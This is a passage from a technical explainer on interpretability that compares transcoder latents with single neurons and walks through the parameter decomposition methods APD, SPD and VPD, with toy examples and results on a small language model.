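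A transcoder latent counts as a neuron feature if its encoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with a neuron's read direction, and its decoder direction has one above 0.6 or 0.7 with that neuron's write direction. In most of the transcoders these latents form a separate cluster, which makes the threshold less arbitrary. A neuron feature is active on a subset of the contexts where its neuron is active, about a third as often.

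Neuron features make up a small part of a dictionary but are active much more often than the other latents. Two thirds of the way through the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, they are 8.9% of the latents and 63.8% of the activations. At that depth, their share of activations ranged from 38% to 83% across the transcoders with the lower threshold. With the higher threshold, their share averaged over the second half of each model ranged from 14% to 59%. Early layers mostly have far fewer neuron features.

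The researchers used three tests to separate neuron features from the other latents. To see which latents recur, they trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of the same Gemma model, changing only the random starting values:

| Latents in the dictionary | Latents that recur in the other run | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
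| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

A dictionary with 30 times as many latents had only slightly more than twice as many that recur. The total of 22,000 recurring latents is close to 20,480, which is twice the number of neurons in the layer. If an inventory should be a closed list, the recurring latents are the part of a transcoder that behaves like one, and that part is comparable in size to the list of neurons the architecture already provides.

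These results are for TopK transcoders. In JumpReLU transcoders, where each latent has its own learned threshold, 67,000 of 262,000 latents recurred, but only 13,000 were neuron features. Most of the recurring latents therefore have no obvious connection to single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for them, and they are the study's best evidence that transcoders find something stable beyond neurons.

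Their second test quantified Olah's idea. The Jacobian of a transcoder is a sum with one term per active latent, so they could measure how much each group of latents contributed to the match with the MLP's Jacobian. The cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other latents together. The test somewhat favours neurons, since the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum over neurons, but a latent that stood for a real combination of neurons should have added to the match too.

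Finally, they measured how far latents moved during training. In the TopK transcoders, neuron features ended up nearly at right angles to their random starting directions, while the other latents kept a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs. When they instead started every encoder direction at a neuron, the share of latents whose encoder resembled a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. The reconstruction loss evidently does not determine most of the dictionary.

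### Better reconstruction, worse replacement

If neurons account for so much of a transcoder, it should be possible to skip the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the 32 to 128 most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. Pruning alone worked badly, and in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model the error was larger than the variance of the original output. They then trained a single linear map to correct the pruned output.

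With that map, the pruned neurons still reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately than transcoders did. But replacing the model's MLPs with pruned neurons changed its next-token predictions less than replacing them with transcoders did. This pattern held across models. The two measures can disagree because later layers don't use some of the MLP's output, but reconstruction accuracy still counts it.

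This supports the suspicion that transcoders use much of their capacity on things that don't affect the model's predictions. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the linear map's training loss included the difference in predictions, while a standard transcoder's loss covers only the layer's output. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma transcoders did better than neurons on a measure of how completely attribution graphs explain a prompt.

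The interpretability results were also mixed. Neurons were about as easy to tell apart by theme as transcoder latents when judged on their strongest activations, but harder when judged over their whole range of activation. Transcoders were clearly better at detecting very specific patterns. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the researchers picked the unit that best detected the pair, then checked whether the passage that activated that unit most contained the pair. The passage contained it for 75.6% of the pairs with a Gemma transcoder and for almost none with neurons.

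A case study of arithmetic shows how closely a transcoder's latents can match a network's neurons. Earlier work had traced two-number addition in a Llama model to 28 neurons in one layer, and switching them off cut accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the 87 latents of a published transcoder that write to the same part of the residual stream, and removing them cut accuracy to 30.6%. Of these latents, 63 closely matched the neurons. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, but they must contribute something once the 63 are gone, because removing only the 63 left accuracy at 75.2%. This doesn't quite fit the researchers' suspicion that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete training.

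### Whether neurons are back as candidates

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because single neurons respond to unrelated things, so returning to neurons would reverse that move. But neurons have advantages as units. A neuron's read and write directions are the network's own weights, so the objection about functional form doesn't apply to it. Everyone who analyzes the network gets the same list of neurons, and together those neurons make up the whole MLP. Unlike the architecture's operators, neurons also differ from one trained network to another, because training sets their read and write directions.

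Neurons lack a constant meaning. When asked to translate the Russian word for "red", the Gemma model activates one neuron that responds to both "red" and "transparent", another that responds to colours in general, and a third that responds to words that sound like "red" or "Ted". One transcoder has a latent whose strongest activations are all on "red", and its write direction has a similarity of 0.85 to a weighted sum of four neurons' write directions. The latent is certainly a better label than the individual neurons. It is harder to say whether the network treats "red" as a unit at that point or only adds up what the separate neurons write, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far such latents are present in the model.

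Korznikov and colleagues' second experiment gives a reason not to trust neurons too far. They trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer with 8,192, as a model of what might happen when a network has too few neurons for its features. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. One mixed body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. The dense network's neurons are therefore the wrong list of its operations, and the right list would be the sparse layer's neurons.

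Large models probably contain both situations. Transcoder features overlap most with neurons in late layers. Early layers have a low share of neuron features, which suggests that more of their computation is spread across neurons. Neurons may be a better unit for mixture-of-experts models, which have many of them. One layer of such a Qwen model has 131,584 neurons, so a transcoder of the usual size has only about two latents per neuron. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one, it matched only 25.6% of the neurons, and they advise against training transcoders for such models.

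A list of neurons also can't separate two functions that one neuron performs. If half of what a neuron does belongs to "red" and half to "transparent", both halves use the same weights. Splitting the weights in some way other than by neuron would allow units smaller than a neuron that are still made of the network's own parameters.

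## How parameter decomposition splits the weights

A language model's weights store the facts it has learned, but seldom in an identifiable place. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a short account of the interpretability company's recent work, gives the example that Paris is the capital of France. The weights behind this fact may belong to many neurons in several layers, and those neurons may also be used for other things. Most prompts have nothing to do with Paris, so on those prompts researchers should be able to remove the fact from the weights without changing what the model writes.

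In parameter decomposition, all the weights of a network form one long vector $\theta$. Researchers look for parameter components $P_1,\dots,P_C$, which are vectors of the same length that add up to $\theta$. A single weight of 0.7 might get 0.5 from one component, 0.3 from another and −0.1 from a third. A component can therefore be smaller than a neuron, but it can also span several neurons, attention heads or layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes components as "steps in the neural network's algorithm" and contrasts them with representations of the input. If this is right, components are the operations that sparse autoencoders leave out.

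A vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in endlessly many ways, so researchers need a reason to prefer one. They rely on the fact that a network doesn't use all its weights on every input. For example, the XOR network's output weight of −2 matters only when both inputs are on.

### Four demands on the pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues, who developed the most recent method, train components to meet four demands:

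1. The components add up to the network's weights.
2. On any input, the network needs as few of them as possible.
3. On any input, switching off the components that the network doesn't need, in any combination and by any amount, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

The components must add up to the weights, or they could come from an unrelated network that gives the same answers. The network must need only a few of them at once, or every single weight could be its own component. Each component must also be simple, or the whole network could be one component. The requirement about combinations is less obvious, and a small matrix shows why it matters.

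Suppose a layer multiplies its input by

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=A+B,\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

On the input (1, 0), the layer outputs (2, 0). It needs only $A$, because $B$ multiplies the second entry, which is zero. On (0, 1), it needs only $B$. Another exact split of the same matrix is

$$W=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\3&3\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-3&3\end{pmatrix},$$

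but here the layer needs both pieces on (1, 0) and both on (0, 1). If the inputs were always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), this second split would be the better one, since each input would need only one piece. If inputs pointed in all directions, no split into two would do better than needing both almost every time, and it would make sense to treat $W$ as a single two-dimensional mechanism. The inputs therefore settle the choice that the weights alone leave open. The price is that the list of pieces depends on the data researchers use to find it.

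We could also write $A$ as the sum of three pieces, $A$, $A$ and $-A$. Someone could claim that the layer needs only the first copy on the input (1, 0).

| Pieces switched on | First entry of the output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| First copy of $A$ | 2 |
| Both copies of $A$ | 4 |
| First copy of $A$, and $-A$ | 0 |
| All three | 2 |

The correct value is 2. The claim passes if researchers test it only by removing the second copy and $-A$ together. It fails the any-combination rule, because restoring only the second copy gives 4 and restoring only $-A$ gives 0. All three pieces would have to count as needed on this input to satisfy the rule, so the requirement to use few pieces favours the single $A$.

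### A lookup table that adds up to the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition of a whole network that has one component $\theta_x$ for every training input $x$, chosen so that the network with weights $\theta_x$ gives the right output on $x$. One more component holds the remainder, $\theta-\sum_x\theta_x$. Each $\theta_x$ counts as needed only on its own input, and the remainder counts as never needed. The components add up exactly to the weights, and each training input needs just one of them. But they only store outputs. Someone could build them without looking inside the network, and they can't be used to predict what it does on a new input.

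The split into $A$, $A$ and $-A$ is a lookup table of this kind with two entries. If the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0) each get a copy of $A$, the remainder is $W-2A = B-A$. Braun and colleagues made an earlier version of the argument using a set of expert networks for different tasks, again with a final component that makes the components sum to the original weights.

The any-combination rule excludes these tables because, on input $x$, the components for all other inputs count as unneeded. Researchers may switch on any of them, but a component built for another input will generally change the output on $x$.

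The rule also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. Suppose the network needs the set of components $S_1$ on input $x_1$ and the set $S_2$ on input $x_2$. Then the network with all the components in either set should give approximately the right output on both:

$$f\Big(x_1;\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}P_i\Big)\approx f(x_1;\theta),\qquad f\Big(x_2;\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}P_i\Big)\approx f(x_2;\theta).$$

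On $x_1$, the network doesn't need the extra components from $S_2$, so leaving them on does no harm. In the small example, combining $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ gives $W$, which is right on both inputs, but combining the lookup table's two explanations gives $2A$, which wrongly outputs 4 on (1, 0). With ordinary circuits, there is no guarantee that combined explanations stay correct. With parameter decomposition, researchers could in principle start with single prompts, merge the results into an account of something narrow, such as closing brackets, and continue until they had covered the whole network. This would turn a collection of execution traces into a program listing.

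Requiring the components to add up to the weights also limits how much researchers can miss when their data is incomplete. If they never tried the XOR network on the input (1, 1), its weight of −2 would still have to appear in some component, so they would at least know that part of the network remained unexplained.

### Whether mechanisms add up

All this assumes that a network's mechanisms, if it has any, sit in its weights as a sum, and that removing the unneeded terms leaves the output roughly as it was. Braun and colleagues call this the assumption of parameter linearity. It doesn't imply that the outputs of the mechanisms add up. If a network multiplies its input by two matrices in a row, and two components each have a part in both matrices, the result is

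$$(A_2+B_2)(A_1+B_1)=A_2A_1+B_2B_1+A_2B_1+B_2A_1.$$

In the last two terms, one component acts on the other's output. On an input that needs only the first component, every term except $A_2A_1$ must be negligible.

Theoretical constructions of networks that compute in superposition meet this condition up to a small amount of noise, and Braun and colleagues found that it held approximately in their toy networks. Whether it holds in a large network is an empirical question. Bushnaq and colleagues add that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

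### Choosing components by their gradients

Braun and colleagues introduced the first of three closely related methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Its components are as large as the network itself. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Measure how far the sum of the components is from the network's weights, as a mean squared error.
2. For each input, estimate how much each component matters, using gradients.
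3. Run the network again with only the $k$ components that matter most, and measure how far its output is from the original.
4. Add up a penalty on the complexity of the components in use.
5. Adjust the components to reduce all three measures.

The estimate in step 2 is

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta)}{\partial\theta}\cdot P_c\Big)^2},$$

where $f_o$ is one of the network's $d$ outputs. The dot product approximates how much that output would change if component $c$ disappeared. In the small example, on the input (1, 0), $A$ gets an attribution of $\sqrt{2^2/2}\approx1.41$ and $B$ gets 0. If $A$ is split into $A$, $A$ and $-A$, each of the three pieces gets 1.41, so none of them looks removable. The gradient therefore serves as a cheap substitute for testing every combination, which would take far too many runs.

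The complexity penalty in step 4 raises the singular values of each component's matrices to a power between 0 and 1 and adds them up. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values, so the penalty favours components that read and write few directions. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the components to reproduce some of the network's intermediate activations, since otherwise the components might reach the same output by a different computation.

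The losses come from counting the bits needed to describe what the network used on an input. Naming one of $C$ components takes $\log_2C$ bits, and each component in use adds $\alpha$ bits for each unit of its rank. With 1,024 components, two rank-one pieces that always work together take $20+2\alpha$ bits if they are separate and $10+2\alpha$ if they are merged. The shortest description merges everything into the original network when $\alpha$ is zero and breaks everything into rank-one pieces when $\alpha$ is very large. The researcher therefore sets how finely the method splits the network by choosing $\alpha$, and a closed list of units would need some independent reason for that choice.

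Gradients are only accurate for small changes, so they can be wrong about the effect of turning a component fully off. For example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-2b)$ outputs 0 when $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Small changes to either weight leave the output at 0, so both weights have a gradient of zero, but removing the −2 raises the output to 1.

APD had other practical problems. In the worst case, its memory use grows with the square of the number of weights. Its results also depended heavily on $k$, and nobody would know the right value for a real model.

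### Random masks

Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with subcomponents. A subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, made of a read direction $V_c$ and a write direction $U_c$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $U_{i,c}V_{j,c}$. The piece $A$ above reads along (1, 0) and writes (2, 0). A subcomponent of a 768-by-3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers, while the full matrix takes 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, and needs to if it handles features in superposition. Subcomponents that always work together have to be grouped into larger components afterwards.

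Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) also drops the gradient estimate and the number $k$. A small network learns to predict each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c(x)$, a score from 0 to 1 for how far the network needs it on that input. The method then draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by the mask

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c.$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays fully on, and one with importance 0 can be anywhere between off and on. For the neuron above with $a=b=1$, masks $m_a$ and $m_b$ on the two weights give $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_a-2m_b)$, which stays at zero for every value of $m_a$ as long as $m_b$ is at least 0.5. The weight on $a$ therefore has importance 0, and the weight on $b$ has importance 0.5.

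SPD trains the importance scores and the subcomponents together with four losses. The first keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. The next two compare the output of the randomly masked network with the original output, one masking all matrices at once and the other masking a single matrix at a time. These two losses raise a subcomponent's score when masking it changes the output. Scores of 1 everywhere would satisfy both losses perfectly, so the last loss pushes the scores down by penalizing the sum of $|g_c|^p$ over all the subcomponents.

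### What the methods found in toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested SPD on the same networks and some harder ones. The simplest network squeezes five inputs into two numbers and then rebuilds them,

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b),$$

where $W$ has two rows and five columns. Each column matters only when its input is on, so the expected answer is five pieces with one column each. A standard method such as singular value decomposition could find at most two, because $W$ has only two rows.

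In a harder network, 50 neurons compute 100 functions of the form $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$, so each neuron has to help with several functions. The input matrix is expected to split into one piece per function. Other versions spread the neurons over two or three layers.

| Toy network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions | Directions nearly exact (cosine 0.998), lengths 11% too short | Directions exact (1.000), lengths within 1% |
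| 40 inputs in 10 dimensions | Directions nearly exact (0.996), lengths 6.5% too short | Directions exact (1.000), lengths within 1% |
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions, with an identity matrix in the middle | Failed | Five pieces for $W$, two for the identity matrix |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons | One component for each function, some partly covering a second | 100 pieces for the input matrix, a single 50-dimensional block for the output matrix |
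| 100 functions, neurons spread over two layers | Same, with more mixing | Same as with one layer, with slightly exaggerated weights |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons over three layers | Struggled because of its sensitivity to settings | Succeeded, with some dependence on the random seed |

To check the any-combination rule, Braun and colleagues switched off a random half of the components at a time in the 100-function network. The output barely changed when the components responsible for the active inputs stayed on, but became much worse when those components were switched off. Some components still helped compute a second function, so the error rose whenever an input used that function.

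The identity matrix is an especially useful test because it passes everything through, so a transcoder could keep splitting its work into finer latents to make them sparser. SPD found only two subcomponents, because extra ones would have made the sum wrong, and both were needed on almost every input. This is good evidence that requiring a fixed sum prevents at least one way the number of units can grow without limit.

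The results on the output matrix in the 100-function network are less conclusive. Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure beforehand whether its mechanisms were 100 separate pieces or one large block. APD found 100 pieces and SPD found the block. Because SPD's pieces mixed functions less and matched the original weights better, they concluded that APD was wrong, probably because of a bad choice of $k$. That is reasonable, but this part of the test had no known answer to check against. SPD can also be made to split the block into roughly one piece per function by setting the penalty on importance scores too high. The scores then fall well below 1 and the output gets worse, which would be the warning sign in a network with unknown mechanisms.

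Local loss landscape decomposition (Chrisman and colleagues, 2025) decomposes gradients. As Bushnaq and colleagues summarise it, the method compares the network's output on each input with a baseline output and computes the gradient of the difference with respect to the weights. It then searches for low-rank directions in weight space, a few of which add up to the gradient on any one input. The result describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights, so it can miss the effect of removing a weight, as in the example with the −2. SPD tests removals directly, but has to run the masked network to do so.

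### The worst masks a search can find

Random masks can miss a bad decomposition. Suppose we add 100 pairs of spurious pieces to the split of $W$ into $A$ and $B$. In each pair, one piece adds 0.1 to the top-left weight and the other subtracts 0.1. If all 200 count as unneeded on the input (1, 0), their effects mostly cancel under random masks, and the typical error is about 0.4. But switching on all the pieces that add and none that subtract gives an output of 12 instead of 2.

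When Bushnaq and colleagues turned to language models, they found that decompositions trained with random masks had weaknesses of this kind. A search could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing. They therefore added this search to the training. They described the resulting method, adversarial parameter decomposition, in April 2026 and published it in May. It is abbreviated VPD, after the V in "adversarial", because the name APD was taken.

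Let $l$ number the weight matrices, $c$ the subcomponents, $b$ the $B$ texts that training processes together, and $t$ the $T$ tokens in each. VPD keeps the difference between each matrix and the sum of its subcomponents,

$$\Delta^l=W^l-\sum_cU_c^l(V_c^l)^\top,$$

as an extra component, so the sum is always exact. This extra component always has importance 0, which means that the search can switch it off too. The full loss is

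$$\mathcal L_{\text{VPD}}=\beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{stoch}}+\beta_3\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}+\beta_4\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}+\beta_5\mathcal L_{\Delta},$$

with

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}&=\max_{r}\ \frac1B\sum_bD\big(f(x_b;W),\,f(x_b;W'(r))\big),\\
\mathcal L_{\text{stoch}}&=\frac1B\sum_bD\big(f(x_b;W),\,f(x_b;W'(r))\big)\quad\text{for random } r,\\
\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}&=\frac1{BT}\sum_{b,t,l,c}\big|g^l_{b,t,c}\big|^p,\\
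\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}&=\frac1{BT}\sum_{b,t,l,c}\big|g^l_{b,t,c}\big|^p\log_2\Big(1+\sum_{b',t'}\big|g^l_{b',t',c}\big|^p\Big),\\
\mathcal L_{\Delta}&=\frac1N\sum_l\sum_{i,j}\big(\Delta^l_{ij}\big)^2.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $W'(r)$ is the weights after masking, $N$ is the number of weights, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the masked network's predictions are from the original network's.

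| Loss | What it enforces | Coefficient for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ | Same output under the worst masks found | 0.5 |
| $\mathcal L_{\text{stoch}}$ | Same output under random masks | 0.5 |
| $\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}$ | Few pieces needed on each token | 0.0002 |
| $\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}$ | No piece that does several unrelated jobs | 0.0001 |
| $\mathcal L_{\Delta}$ | Subcomponents that nearly add up to the weights without the extra component | 10,000,000 |

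The last coefficient is very large because the average squared difference for a single weight is tiny. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training because large values make training easier, while small ones bring $\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}$ closer to a count of the pieces in use. VPD searches for bad masks by adjusting the numbers $r$ with gradient ascent on the error, keeping them between 0 and 1.

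The frequency loss deals with a weakness of rank-one pieces. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

is a rank-one matrix that splits into two others. If the two inputs are never on together, the network needs one piece per input either way, and $\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}$ is the same for both versions. Suppose the network needs the unsplit piece on eight tokens, four for each input. Leaving out the division by $BT$, the frequency loss is $8\log_2 9\approx25.4$ for the single piece and $2\times4\log_2 5\approx18.6$ for the pair, so the split wins. The same penalty could separate a neuron's weights for "red" from its weights for "transparent". Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of this problem in some decompositions, where one subcomponent took part in two unrelated computations, one when its reading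 was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They arrived at the formula largely by trial and error, and supported it with an argument that pieces in frequent use have to be stored more precisely.

VPD also predicts importance differently. In SPD, each subcomponent has its own small network, which receives only how strongly the input points along that subcomponent's read direction. VPD uses one transformer that receives the activations at every layer and every position in the text, so its predictions can reflect that a later layer will cancel what an earlier subcomponent has written. This transformer has eight layers and a width of 2,048, whereas the language model it describes has four layers and a width of 768. Because the transformer is separate from the language model, only half of a rule such as "when the text mentions Paris, write in French" comes from the language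 model's weights. The weights contain the subcomponent's read and write directions, while the transformer predicts when the subcomponent matters.

### How much robustness to demand

An unlimited search for bad masks would also reject good decompositions. Suppose a network in superposition has 1,000 circuits that are idle on some input, and each adds a stray +0.01 or −0.01 to the output. These contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.3. A search that switches off only the circuits with negative contributions raises the total to about 5. Researchers would want to call all these circuits unneeded on that input, but they can't under the any-combination rule, taken literally.

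This is nearly the same arithmetic as for the 100 spurious pairs, but the masks that expose those pairs do damage on every input with a nonzero first entry. The stray contributions change sign from one input to the next, so masks tuned to one input are mostly harmless on others. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore limit how closely the search can adapt to a single text. For evaluation, they look for one set of masks that does damage across a whole batch of texts. In training, where starting a new search each time would take too much compute, they carry the masks over from one batch to the next and update them three times at each training step.

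They have no fully satisfying answer to how thorough the search should be. They suggest asking which pieces someone might actually want to switch off. A researcher who removes a model's knowledge of biology switches off the same pieces for every text, and those pieces are unlikely to match the stray contributions on some unrelated prompt. If they did, the edit would go wrong on that prompt and few others. A decomposition that withstands such uses may be good enough, even if a long search can still break it, as it can with their decomposition of a language model.

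Unfortunately, this standard makes faithfulness a matter of degree. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a description without the idle circuits isn't completely faithful, because those circuits play a small part in the computation. They think the much shorter description is usually worth it. Disassembling a program involves no such tradeoff. Researchers who combine explanations of single inputs also need to know how much error they can tolerate, since each combination switches on more pieces that were supposed not to matter. Nobody yet knows how much robustness is needed for the combined explanation to hold.

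The rule may also be too strict because VPD masks rank-one subcomponents separately, even when they belong to one larger mechanism and would only ever be removed together. Masking two of them separately tests a whole square of possible masks, rather than only the line through it that would be tested if they were one component. Grouping subcomponents during training could avoid this, but VPD groups them afterwards, and only by whether they matter on the same token. This can miss a mechanism in an attention layer, where one subcomponent may matter on the current token and another on an earlier one.

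### Short descriptions of the wrong thing

VPD looks for a short list of the weights a network needs on each input. Researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, and Bushnaq and colleagues call the length of the list "merely a proxy measure" for that.

The XOR network's two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. A parameter decomposition could split the input weights into a piece that sends $a$ to both neurons and a piece that sends $b$ to both. There are only two pieces, and each is as simple as possible, but neither contains the network's interesting operation, detecting that both inputs are on. That operation comes from the −1 and the ReLU, which act on the sum of the two pieces' outputs. APD and SPD don't decompose constants such as the −1, and treat them as one component that is always on.

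Rank is also an imperfect measure of simplicity. Braun and colleagues point out that it depends on how the architecture divides the weights into layers. If one network does a computation in a single layer and another spreads essentially the same computation over two, the second can have a higher total rank and look more complicated. The frequency loss fixes another flaw of rank, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect there may be more. They consider finding a general measure of how computationally simple a piece of the weights is to be an open problem.

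To describe the computation itself, researchers would have to work out how several pieces interact at a neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues have some preliminary evidence that these interactions are simpler than they might be. They suspect this is a side effect of the any-combination rule, since it would be hard to switch pieces off freely if many of them interacted at the same neurons.

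## What parameter decomposition has found in language models

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model they had trained on the Pile, a large public text dataset. About 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters are in the table that converts tokens to vectors and back, which the researchers did not decompose. VPD decomposed the other 28 million, which form 24 weight matrices, six in each layer.

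The method had 38,912 subcomponents available, and 9,972 were in use at the end of training, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. About 2.1% of those in use, or 205, are needed for a typical token.

| Layer | Subcomponents available | In use | Needed on a typical token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 45 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 848 | 19 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 50 |
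| 4 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92 |

A subcomponent consists of at most 3,840 numbers, so the 205 active on a typical token contain fewer than 800,000 numbers in total, compared with 28 million in the matrices. This is a large reduction if those 205 really account for the model's computation on that token.

### How much of the model the subcomponents reproduce

A language model's loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The original model's loss is 2.71. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the extra component that makes the sum exact, then measured the loss with different subcomponents switched on:

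| What stays on | Loss | Share of the original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed subcomponents fully, the others by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
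| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the probability of the correct token falls by about a fifth on average. The gap looks much worse in the last column because a model's loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly afterwards. The researchers found only one other study that reports this measure. In that study, replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million latents recovered 10%. By that standard, 8% to 27% for a whole model is a good result, though the two models are hardly comparable.

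The table also shows that the subcomponents VPD counts as unneeded together lower the loss. The loss is 2.94 with all of them off, 2.84 with all of them on by random amounts, and 2.72 with all of them fully on.

The search for bad masks gives a much less favourable picture. Bushnaq and colleagues let it run for different numbers of steps on 128 texts of 512 tokens, looking for one set of masks that does damage across all the texts:

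| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked network is therefore far worse than uniform guessing, even though the search can't switch off any subcomponent with an importance of 1. Stray contributions on a single text can't fully explain this, since the same masks have to work on all 128 texts. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, for the reasons in the previous section, but they suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible and call their search method relatively primitive. For now, the claim that a subcomponent doesn't matter on a given input holds for most ways of switching subcomponents off but fails badly for some.

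### The comparison with transcoders

The researchers also trained transcoders and cross-layer transcoders on the same model, replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose. Active units are hard to count fairly because an MLP has two weight matrices, each with its own subcomponents, while one cross-layer latent writes to several layers. The researchers therefore counted active units per module, active units per reconstructed MLP output, and total parameters in the active units. By all three measures, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did at the same sparsity.

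The contest wasn't even, since VPD trains on the model's final output and a standard transcoder trains on the output of one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained further transcoders on the final output. This raises the question of what each transcoder should receive as input when the earlier layers also have transcoders. It could receive the activations of the original model, or activations that include the errors of the transcoders before it. If a transcoder computed what its MLP computes, the choice would make little difference. It made a large difference to the rise in loss:

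| | Tested on the original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Transcoders trained together learn to compensate for one another's errors, so they fail when those errors change. Under the conditions they were trained for, VPD no longer had a general lead over them, and the best of them beat it. VPD did about equally well whether or not those conditions held, as one would expect if its subcomponents are parts of the MLPs rather than substitutes for them.

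These counts leave out the separate transformer that VPD uses to predict causal importance, which transcoders don't have. Some of VPD's efficiency may come from this predictor, and the comparisons can't separate its contribution from that of the decomposition.

To compare interpretability, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several passages that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick out the odd one. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. VPD subcomponents scored about as well as standard transcoder latents and better than the latents of transcoders trained on the final output. This was true only when the researchers ignored importance scores below 0.1. Without that cutoff, the subcomponents scored much lower. The researchers defend the cutoff by pointing out that it raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

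### A stable number of subcomponents, but not the same ones

Transcoders and SAEs are prone to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. The any-combination rule should prevent this in VPD, just as it excludes lookup tables.

The researchers tested this by giving VPD between half and four times the original number of subcomponents, or about 19,000 to 156,000. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and reconstruction and sparsity hardly changed. This count is lower than the 9,972 above because it includes only subcomponents that are active at least once in a million tokens. In the transcoders, by contrast, the number of active latents rose almost in proportion to dictionary size, from 4,000 to 32,000. The researchers report that the subcomponent count also stayed flat in every other model they have decomposed, including a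 smaller language model trained on simple stories. This is the best evidence so far that a learned inventory for a network can have a definite size.

They also matched units between small and large dictionaries, counting two write directions as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. In the smaller transcoder, 57% of the latents had more than one match in the larger one, a sign of splitting. For VPD the figure was 2.7%. This low figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems, because VPD subcomponents from different runs often don't match at all, which also lowers the share with multiple matches.

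Bushnaq and colleagues measured that problem directly by training each method with five different random starting points. For every unit in one run, they found the most similar unit in another, then averaged the similarities:

| Method | Average best match between runs |
|---|---|
| Standard transcoders | 0.81 |
| Standard cross-layer transcoders | 0.61 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
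| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
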